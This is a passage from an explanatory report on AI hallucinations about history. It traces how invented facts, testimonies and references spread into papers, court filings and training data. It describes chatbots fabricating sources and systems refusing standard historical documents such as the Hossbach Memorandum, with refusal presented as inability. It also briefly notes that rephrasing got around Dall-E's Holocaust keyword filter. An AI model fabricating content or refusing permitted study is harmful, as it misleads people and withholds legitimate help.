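| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% (14) | 57.9% (16) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% (12) | 57.6% (15) |

On the rescaled figures, the models did only slightly better when they no longer had to distinguish direct evidence from inference, and GPT-4-Turbo did worse. Their main difficulty was therefore with the historical facts.

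GPT-4-Turbo scored 55% on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE and 39% on questions about the period after 1500 CE, even though far more writing survives about recent centuries. A model can answer many questions about early societies from general rules, such as that nobody had writing in 7000 BCE, but a question about a particular seventeenth-century kingdom requires a particular fact. By region, GPT-4-Turbo did worst on Oceania (38%) and sub-Saharan Africa (43%) and best on Latin America (49%). Europe, at 44%, was close to the average, so the amount of text about a region doesn't explain the whole pattern.

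The test has no human baseline. Because the models had to choose an answer, it measures what they didn't know rather than how often they would invent something if they were free to abstain. The results page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* covers only seven models, so the 46% is a result from 2024 and is weak evidence about the systems people use now. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, found that nobody had systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks.

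Scores on school history are much higher. In August 2026, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues gave eight models the official history papers from the 2023 to 2025 Polish school-leaving exams (*Lost in Historical Time?*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while Polish pupils averaged 44.1%. Every model scored high enough to rank in about the top 6% of pupils. The exams and their official answers are online, so they may have been in some models' training data.

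Almost all the models did worse on Polish history than on the rest. The gap was negligible for the two leading models and ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points for the other six. These results support the idea that nationally specific history is harder for models, but also suggest that the gap shrinks as models improve.

The hardest questions concerned the order of events and documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overall leader, got no marks in any of its three attempts at identifying which of three documents was written first, and three other models also failed every time. On a similar question, most models compared what the documents described instead of who wrote them and when. When an essay question called for an argument against a thesis, GPT-5.4 failed to provide one in two thirds of its attempts. But essays that argued for the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, almost the same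 as the 14.69 for those that argued for the right side, so the high essay scores are poor evidence of historical judgement.

A high score on school history doesn't imply specialist knowledge. GPT-4-Turbo scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high-school world history but only 46% on the Seshat questions. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that performance collapsed as the tests moved from Western to global history, from multiple choice to open answers, and to questions that the models could not have seen before. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on research questions about the Chinese imperial examination system and found that even the best ones struggled. The Polish result doesn't fully fit Hutchinson's findings, because the models did very well even though many of the questions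 were open-ended. The degree of specialisation probably matters more than the format of the answer.

### Contested events and an invented dam

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested how language models write about the past as well as how they answer questions about it. The researchers collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a false one that a government or movement had promoted. They turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a book chapter and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each reply was closer to the factual account.

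With neutral requests, the share of replies that failed this test ranged from 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) to 31.6% (Mistral 7B). In one case, a vague request led to a hallucination. The request was for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, the year a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym and spread radiation across the Urals. The request did not name Kyshtym, and the reply instead described an invented disaster, in which a dam on the "Nyadverka River" burst on 24 August and killed hundreds of people. No government had promoted that story.

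The percentages are rough. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, and the judges differed widely. One put GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate at 8%, and another put it at 28%. The five models were also small or medium-sized, and seven countries supplied 84% of the events. The models' ranking is more reliable, because all three judges placed Grok-3-mini best and Mistral 7B worst.

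### A collection of errors about Black American and Puerto Rican history

In 2026, the AI Hallucinations Project at the City University of New York published a dataset of errors that AI systems made about history. The group asked GPT-5, Gemini and Claude short questions about the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, beginning with words such as "who", "when" or "why". Each entry contains the question, the unedited reply and a correction that a person checked against an archival source. The archives include the Center for Puerto Rican Studies and the Schomburg Center for Research in Black Culture. According to the project's *Final White Paper*, the dataset has more than 150 entries, of which the website shows 147.

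The group sorted the errors into seven types, including invented people, wrong dates, wrong places and "erasure by omission". The collection covers more than hallucinations, because an omission is a false answer only if it makes the rest of the reply untrue. It is also uneven, because the Black American part builds on an earlier dataset, while the group scaled back the Puerto Rican part when checking took longer than planned.

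Like Full Fact's list of 39 errors, the collection gives no error rate, because it leaves out the correct replies. It also can't show whether chatbots make more errors about Black American history than about another subject, such as the history of Ohio's railways. That would require comparable questions on both subjects and a record of every reply. The collection is more useful for studying how an error arises or retesting a model later, because each entry includes the original question and a place to check the answer.

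### UNESCO's report on the Holocaust

The most widely quoted warning about AI and history is *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report that UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress commissioned and published. It raises five concerns: AI may invent facts about the Holocaust, produce fake evidence, fall under the control of people spreading hatred, promote denial because of biased data, and oversimplify the history. Some of these involve deliberate deception, but the report's examples of invention and oversimplification mostly do not.

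ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis and their collaborators supposedly carried out campaigns to drown Jews in rivers and lakes. Makhortykh, who studies AI at the University of Bern, writes that no such campaigns took place. He traces the idea to the "Holocaust by bullets", historians' name for the mass shootings. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, made up quotations from witnesses to support false accounts of massacres. When Bard answered questions about the massacres of 1941 in Liubar, a small town in Ukraine, it included details from Babyn Yar, the far better-known massacre in Kyiv. It was wrong about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part.

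In the Liubar case, as in Setsuko's diary, a famous event took the place of an obscure one. Makhortykh describes a milder form of the problem in search engines. In an earlier study, between 60% and 80% of the top image results for "Holocaust" showed Auschwitz-Birkenau. The pictures were real, but a user would have learned little from them about the Holocaust elsewhere. He notes that companies can make this worse when they try to improve accuracy, because restricting results to a few trusted sources also narrows the range of history that users see.

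Most of the report is a policy argument, and its main evidence about chatbots comes from an audit of 74 questions. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), published in April 2026, gives a full account of such an audit, using answers collected in September 2023. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat 74 questions about wartime atrocities against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in what is now Ukraine. They asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which produced 666 replies.

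The best combination of chatbot and language fully matched the researchers' reference answers only about half the time. For Bing Chat in Ukrainian and Bard in Russian, the share was around 30% or less. The chatbots did better on general questions about the Holocaust, where about 70% of replies from ChatGPT and Bard in English were accurate. Their answers about Babyn Yar were usually right. They did worst on atrocities against Ukrainians. More than half of Bard's replies contained hallucinations, including testimonies from people who never existed. In one reply, Bard claimed that the Lviv pogrom of 1941 was the only time Ukrainians took part in killing Jews.

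ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers when asked in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians, but it did substantially better when the researchers asked the same questions in another language. The model evidently had some of the information but failed to use it in Ukrainian. People in the region where the killings happened were therefore among the most likely to get a wrong answer.

Some questions were about who was to blame, so disagreement with the reference answer could reflect a different interpretation. The researchers also asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so they could not measure random variation between replies. The main limitation is that the results are older than the publication date suggests, and all three products have changed completely since 2023.

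Waddington's more recent checks of seven systems on Nazi-era sources found that some of the same problems continue, though she gives no rates. When she asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz* in a third session, it recommended a supposedly scholarly source that was actually a neo-Nazi edition of the book, with a preface that praised its publisher as a martyr. Another system described a group of figures on a German election poster as idealised "Aryans", when they were antisemitic caricatures of Jewish politicians. The poster's argument depends on that difference, so a blind researcher who relied on the description would have understood it to mean the opposite.

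### Requests for records that never existed

People bring archivists references that chatbots have produced, so archivists see errors that exams miss. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued a public warning in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). ICRC's *Important notice* explains that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

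The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT writes 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions contain invented references. Sarah Falls, who manages the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to check a published work. A librarian can look for a book in the catalogues of other libraries, but a letter may exist only in a box whose contents nobody has fully listed. The library plans to ask researchers to say when a reference came from AI, and will probably limit how long its staff spend checking.

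Librarians in Michigan have also reported more requests for works that don't exist, according to WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026). In Hagley Museum and Library's *AI for Archival Research?*, a staff member writes that chatbots lead researchers to expect material that the library has not yet processed or that does not exist, but also direct people to collections they might otherwise have missed. None of these institutions has published a count of false requests, so the reports show that the problem exists and takes up staff time, but not how large it is.

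The ICRC overstates its case when it writes that generative AI tools "always produce an answer" and cannot indicate that no information exists. DeepSeek's answer to Sand's question about the diary did indicate this. A less obvious problem is that someone who trusts a chatbot's invented reference may conclude that an archive is hiding the document, which the archive can hardly disprove because the document doesn't exist. The ICRC assures readers in the same notice that if they can't find a reference, this "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information".

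### Generated images and blocked subjects

False pictures of the past also circulate on social media. *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, describes a Facebook page that posted an AI-generated image with the caption "liberation of the Auschwitz camp". The prisoners are well fed and well clothed, unlike those in the real photographs from 1945. The same page showed Nancy Green, a formerly enslaved woman who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes, as white. AAP had earlier found that such pages gather huge followings, so whoever runs this one may only have wanted an audience. The details may be wrong because the image model filled in what the user had not specified, much as a language model fills in a missing date.

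An attempt to avoid one bias can also produce a historical error. In February 2024, Google's Gemini caused an international controversy by generating pictures of ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers, the Mail & Guardian reported. False pictures can be harder to correct than false text. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Wise that people can't "unsee" images, and that fake ones may mix with real ones in people's idea of the past. Wise gives no evidence of how many people believed the Auschwitz picture.

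One response is to block the subject, and many image generators refuse requests that contain words such as "Hitler" or "Holocaust". Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs a research laboratory on digital Holocaust memory, accepts that false pictures help deniers. But she told Wise that "we risk making the Holocaust invisible" if people come to rely on AI for information and it avoids this subject but discusses other historical events freely.

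Waddington's experience shows that blocks already interfere with ordinary study. She gave one system a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler discussed his war plans. History students have used it as a standard text for decades. The system replied that it was a language model and was unable to help. Another time, a system began reading the record of Hitler's conference with his commanders in November 1939 and identified its title and date, but then replied that it could not process the document. Waddington describes this as "will not" presented as "cannot". In April 2026 ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 but drew one from 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

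Keyword filters are also easy to get around. In Makhortykh's example, OpenAI's image generator Dall-E moderated requests containing the word "Holocaust", but a description of atrocities against Jews in the twentieth century got past the filter and could produce misleading pictures. Such a filter mostly obstructs people who use the ordinary word for what they are studying. Makhortykh and colleagues recommend that chatbots decline to answer when they lack the information to do so properly. This would have prevented the false account of Liubar without stopping anyone from reading the Hossbach Memorandum. It is harder to build than a keyword filter because the system must detect when it lacks the necessary information.

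### AI as a tool for historians

Historians also use AI to transcribe, translate and search documents, and those who warn about it often use it themselves. Waddington has used it to build archival databases in days, when the work would once have taken months. The Arolsen Archives in Germany, which hold information on about 17.5 million people, use AI to index lists of prisoners and transfers from the Nazi period. According to The Art Newspaper's *Unesco warns that AI could rewrite Holocaust history* (2024), AI helps the archives answer 20,000 queries a year, and Yad Vashem, the Holocaust remembrance centre in Jerusalem, uses it to identify previously unknown victims.

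These uses differ from Sand's test. Willison (2025) points out that one historian who experimented successfully with a model gave it the original documents, so it did not have to recall them from training. This removes the main reason a model would invent a diary, though it can still misreport what it reads.

Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, describes the errors AI makes when he and his colleagues use it to transcribe the registers of the royal prison in colonial Havana, twelve handwritten volumes with tens of thousands of pages. The model reads the handwriting quickly and "for the most part, accurately". Its typical error is to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line that records a prisoner's death. An invented detail is easy to find by comparing it with the page, but a reader of the transcription has no reason to look for a missing line.

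The team therefore has the same page read twice, with neither reading influenced by the other. Suppose each reading misses 5% of marginal notes (the figure is made up). If the misses are independent, both readings miss the same note in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one case in 400, and in the other cases a disagreement between the readings reveals the gap. But a model that finds a faint note hard to read the first time will probably find it hard the second time too, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. The team also records a level of confidence for each field, logs every correction, and leaves decisions that change the meaning of a record to people.

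Sanjurjo gives no error rate, and he acknowledges that the models' biases on Hispanic colonial records remain largely unmeasured. The Polish exam is a rough comparison, because its short-answer questions came with source material. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on questions with only pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on those with tables. So models can work very well with sources they are given, but an exam paper is far easier to read than a notary's handwriting from the 1830s.

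The models did much worse when Sanjurjo's team asked them to write prisoners' biographies. The drafts kept turning into stories of adversity, effort and redemption, even when the researchers told the models to avoid this. The registers mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. Gemini had given Setsuko a similar story of personal change, but in Havana the models did this with real records available, so supplying documents evidently does not prevent it.

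Some historians think AI will soon do much more than transcribe. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) argues that systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra are increasingly able to carry out historical research from beginning to end. He based this on a case in which the model solved a historical problem, though some readers objected that the case was not typical of historians' work. One success doesn't show how often such a system would be right, but it is evidence against Hutchinson's conclusion, earlier that year, that historical reasoning is beyond current models.

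### False accounts and altered sources

Almost all the chatbots' errors in these tests were false accounts of the past that left the sources unchanged. Anyone who obtains the printed copy of Setsuko's diary can show that Gemini was wrong. An altered source does more lasting damage because it misleads anyone who goes back to check. The phrase "rewriting history" covers both false accounts and altered sources, but evidence that chatbots give false accounts is not evidence that documents are changing.

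AI could still affect the sources themselves. Library Learning Space notes that archivists may use it to help decide what to keep and what to discard, and an error there could permanently destroy a document. A generated photograph or testimony could enter a collection as genuine. Most researchers will probably use the Havana database and never open the registers, so they would not find a death that the transcription omitted. Sanjurjo's team guards against this by keeping the model's transcriptions separate from its inferences and recording which model and version produced each value. Others can check the results against the photographs of the pages that the historian Yaimara Izaguirre took in Havana.

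Once people know that AI can fake survivor testimony, a denier can also dismiss a real, unaltered recording as fake, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Makhortykh thinks this may do more harm than the fakes themselves, but he doesn't measure how often it happens.

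## Studies tracing false output into papers, court filings and books

Once a false answer is in a journal article or a court filing, it can mislead people who have never used a chatbot. Researchers have studied this by tracing single falsehoods from document to document and by counting invented references in large collections of papers. Tracing can show how a falsehood spread, but measuring how often this happens requires counting, which usually doesn't reveal what caused each error.

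### Bixonimania, an invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how web text ends up in chatbots' answers. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in early 2024 her team published two blog posts about the disease and uploaded two papers on it to a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

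The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. One paper stated "This entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of chatbots' answers.

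In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said excessive exposure to blue light caused it. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

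The April answers probably came from web search. The first blog post dates from mid-March 2024 and the first preprint from 26 April, and a company would rarely train and release a new model that quickly. She had designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data, and later models may also have learned the name in training.

In November 2024, the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published a paper that treated the invented disease bixonimania as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes and found that those with more screen time tended to have darker ones. In discussing this result, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited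 the invented research. Their measurements don't depend on that claim.

People had invented the disease and put it on the web, and the chatbots repeated the falsehood. The citation resulted from human neglect. Anyone who read the preprints would have seen they were fake, so the authors almost certainly cited one without reading it, and neither the reviewers nor the editors noticed. An AI tool may have suggested the reference, but nobody has shown that it did.

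Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible because many systems favour scholarly sources. Testing it would require a second invented disease with the same publicity but no journal citation.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The newsletter aicentral reports that the retraction followed an inquiry from *Nature*, which published its account of the experiment a week later. The preprint server has also taken down both papers. Several chatbots now describe the disease as fake, though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent at first. In a response to *Nature*, it called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real again, according to Futurism.

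People also spread false versions of the story. In May 2026 a viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter aicentral pointed out that 40 million was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day. But aicentral also wrongly wrote that the journal's peer reviewers had cited the preprints.

The experiment also made its falsehood easy to accept, since the name was new and no reliable page contradicted it. The audits of answers about news similarly found that chatbots accepted false claims more often when no fact-checker had addressed them.

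### Counts of invented references in scientific papers

Invented references are easier to count than most false output, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta in *The Lancet* (2026), reports an audit of 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of medical articles. For every reference with a PubMed number, software compared the title given in the reference with the title registered under that number. If they differed, a language model removed harmless cases such as shortened titles, and the software searched four databases for the remaining references. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained it.

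An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a 12-fold increase in two years, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

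Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the software's verdicts and put its precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be genuine. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team didn't measure how many fabricated references the software missed and couldn't determine what caused the fabrications. Paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake studies for sale, also make up references. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, but 91% of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references.

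Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a total without deciding which individual references were invented. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. A small share of genuine references always fails to match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. That share was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, so the team used it as a baseline:

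invented references ≈ unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the earlier rate

By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). If the trends continued to the end of the year, these four collections alone gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample.

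The two estimates for PubMed Central are far apart. A rate of 0.27%, with about 51 references per paper, comes to nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, while the *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Much of the gap is probably because the audit left out references without a PubMed number, and an invented paper has no number of its own. But the higher figure could also be too high. If authors now cite more work that the databases don't cover, the baseline method counts the extra mismatches as inventions.

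There is good evidence that AI caused much of the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in arXiv fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and the same was true of individual papers. The invented references also distort who gets credit. Those that named a real researcher tended to name a prominent one, with 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable genuine references.

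Existing checks stop few of these references. An estimated 79% of the nonexistent references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references were still in the published version.

### Counts at computing conferences

For *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 738 as invalid, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. Of the invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 135 were to real works but had wrong details.

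The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024. But it never fell below 0.76% in those earlier years, even before ChatGPT's release, so human error probably accounts for about half of the 2025 papers with invalid references. The increase is therefore a better guide to AI's effect than the full 1.61%.

Other audits also used software to find suspect references and people to check them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers more than 17,000 papers from six conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and reports about 300 affected papers as a lower bound. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references, in 14 papers. Confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One reference had a real title and the right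 conference, but every author was wrong.

Expert review doesn't reliably catch such references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated references in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. Of the 30 reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one.

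Counts for the same conferences can conflict. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Russinovich and colleagues that about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, so that rate would mean over 250 papers there. Xu and colleagues found only 68 papers with two or more invalid references at all eight conferences over six years. They compared only titles, so they missed references that combine a real title with invented authors. That could explain some of the difference, but the gap is too large to rely on either figure.

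### An audit that mistook real references for fakes

In January 2026 Kemal İlter, who studies information systems at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He rechecked the result after a reader questioned it, and withdrew it in November. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) now puts the rate of fabricated references in the same papers at 0.14%.

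The original software had read the references from PDF files. The space after a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) can disappear when software extracts text from a PDF. When this happened, the program looked up the DOI with the next word attached, found nothing and counted the reference as a phantom. It also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

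For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files. An automatic check confirmed that 652 of the 939 supposed phantoms were real works, and none of the 939 was a fabrication. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, nine of them in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. Zhao and colleagues found invented references spread more thinly across many papers, but 50 surveys on one subject are too few to show which pattern is typical.

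Nine of the 13 combined pieces of real publications. One cited a well-known 2023 paper on the Self-Refine method with the correct arXiv number, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Software that only looked up the number would have accepted it.

The table compares the audits. It excludes counts of "flagged" references, because these are only suspected fabrications. For example, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 references in submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference for manual checking.

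| Audit | Papers examined | Result | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.47 million medical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | 4,046 fabricated references | About 9% may be genuine; many inventions missed |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers and preprints, 2020 to August 2025 | About 147,000 projected for 2025 | Ordinary mismatches may have become more common |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 AI and security papers, 2020 to 2025 | 738 invalid references | Includes human errors; checks only titles |
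| *HalluCitation Matters* | Over 17,000 language technology papers, 2024 and 2025 | About 300 affected papers | Misses inventions that the software didn't select |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers, up to 2026 | 30 invented references | Strict confirmation may miss some |
| İlter | 50 surveys of language models | 13 fabricated references | One person judged the doubtful cases, with AI help |

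### Court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI system. By June 2026 it reportedly contained 1,598 cases from courts around the world.

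False positives are less likely than in a software audit because a court has considered each case, though a judge may infer AI use from a fake citation without proof. The larger problem is that the count can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. The database also can't include inventions that no one noticed, and the count can rise because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented material.

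Many of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but large law firms make the same errors. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American firm, had acknowledged errors from AI hallucinations in a court filing.

In court, unlike in scientific publishing, the opposing side has a reason to look up every citation, but this check sometimes fails. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge issued an order that relied on two decisions that did not exist, and an appeals court threw the order out in June 2025. This was a more serious failure than a fake citation in a brief because the nonexistent decisions had become part of the court's own reasoning.

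### A book and a transcription system

Steven Rosenbaum's book on truth went through five rounds of editing, and 26 of its quotations still failed when checked against their sources. AI may not have invented all 26, because a quotation can also fail if someone altered or misattributed real words. Editors who work on argument and style may never open the sources, and many publishers leave fact-checking to the author.

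Transcription systems can invent statements even though they have the original speech to work from. In *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues ran thousands of short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example by adding violence to an innocent account. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

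That October, the Associated Press reported that clinicians were writing up appointments with a Whisper-based product that deleted the original audio. A doctor who doubted a sentence in the notes had no recording to check it against.

The 1% figure describes Whisper as it was in early 2023. When the researchers ran the same recordings again that December, many of the inventions had disappeared, and OpenAI released newer transcription models in 2025. The study still shows that a system can add sentences to a source it has been given, but it doesn't provide an error rate for current products.

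### Training models on generated text

Published errors can return to AI systems when developers train new models on them or when a system retrieves them from the web. In experiments with poisoned medical data, even a small amount of false training text affected the models' output. A broader worry is that models will get worse as more of their training text comes from earlier models.

Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case of models training on generated text in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they used no original text after the first round, later models became worse at predicting real text. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different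 colours. The researchers called this process model collapse. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

Rare content disappears first. Suppose that a fact appears in a fraction p of the documents a model generates, and that the next model learns only from a sample of M of those documents. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the fact is

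(1 − p)^M ≈ e^(−pM)

If a fact appears in one document in 10,000 on average, a sample of 10,000 documents has about a 37% chance of missing it. The next model then cannot learn the fact, so it is also missing from everything that model generates. The danger to the historical record here is that obscure people and events disappear, rather than being replaced by false statements.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, that new text on the web is added to the old text and doesn't replace it. They compared the two situations in a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which each generation fits a formula to data produced by the one before. If C is the average squared error of the first generation, then after n generations

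error when new data replaces old = C × n

error when new data joins old ≤ C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65 × C

The second sum stays small because the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its random error shifts the result by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² to the squared error. Their experiments with small language models and with models that generate images and molecules agreed with this result. The models got worse over the generations when the data was replaced, but adding to the data prevented collapse.

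This is a strong reply to the claim that AI-generated text must ruin later models, but it is less reassuring about any particular falsehood. The calculation concerns random errors, which partly cancel out as data accumulates, while a false statement that stays on the web is in every later dataset. Accurate older text can outweigh a false claim about a familiar subject, but not one about bixonimania, because no older text mentions the disease.

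### Evidence of a feedback loop outside the laboratory

If models were learning published fabrications, they should sometimes reproduce them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 passages from medical papers. The researchers removed one reference from each passage and asked 26 models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was one they had previously identified as fabricated.

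The models fabricated a reference in 55.4% of all responses, but they mostly invented new ones instead of repeating the one already in print. On a scale from 0 to 1, the invented titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. The models had no web search, and the older ones were probably trained before many of the fabrications appeared. The experiment is evidence that models have not so far often picked up published fabrications in training and repeated them, but it can't rule this out for later models or rule out repetition by systems that search the web.

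Zhao and colleagues found more evidence that invented references are getting into search tools. A growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, exist only because other papers cite them. An author who checks a reference there may take such an entry as confirmation. The audit has the same weakness, because it accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. It would not have counted an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

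The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...* reports that other articles have already cited some of the fake references found in the *Lancet* audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care, but it gives no count. People also copy errors without AI. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper on a method called AugMix in 16 conference papers, and traced it to a likely source, the citation button on a website that hosts conference submissions.

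Wikipedia is important for both routes because developers train on it and chatbots often cite it. In 2024, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff estimated that about 5% of the English-language articles created that August contained substantial AI text. They had set their detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so some of the 5% are false alarms, and AI text isn't necessarily false. In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that don't exist. Wikipedia can also help correct falsehoods. It now has an article that identifies the disease bixonimania as fake, which chatbots can find when they search.

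In a complete loop, an AI system invents a falsehood, someone publishes it, a later system repeats it from that publication, and someone publishes it again as a result. Bixonimania came close, but people invented it. AI-invented references have reached journals, search tools and other papers, but none of these studies traces one through a second AI system and back into print.

A loop is self-reinforcing only if each published falsehood leads to more than one new copy on average. If the average were 0.2, a thousand inventions would lead to 250 further copies in total before the spread stopped. None of the studies measures this average. Even without a loop, the rise in invented references since 2024 could come entirely from more authors using AI and not checking its output.

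### Checking references before publication

Corrections after publication are rare. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland. The auditors therefore want journals to check every reference automatically before peer review. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 70% of the 94 respondents strongly supported automated checks at submission.

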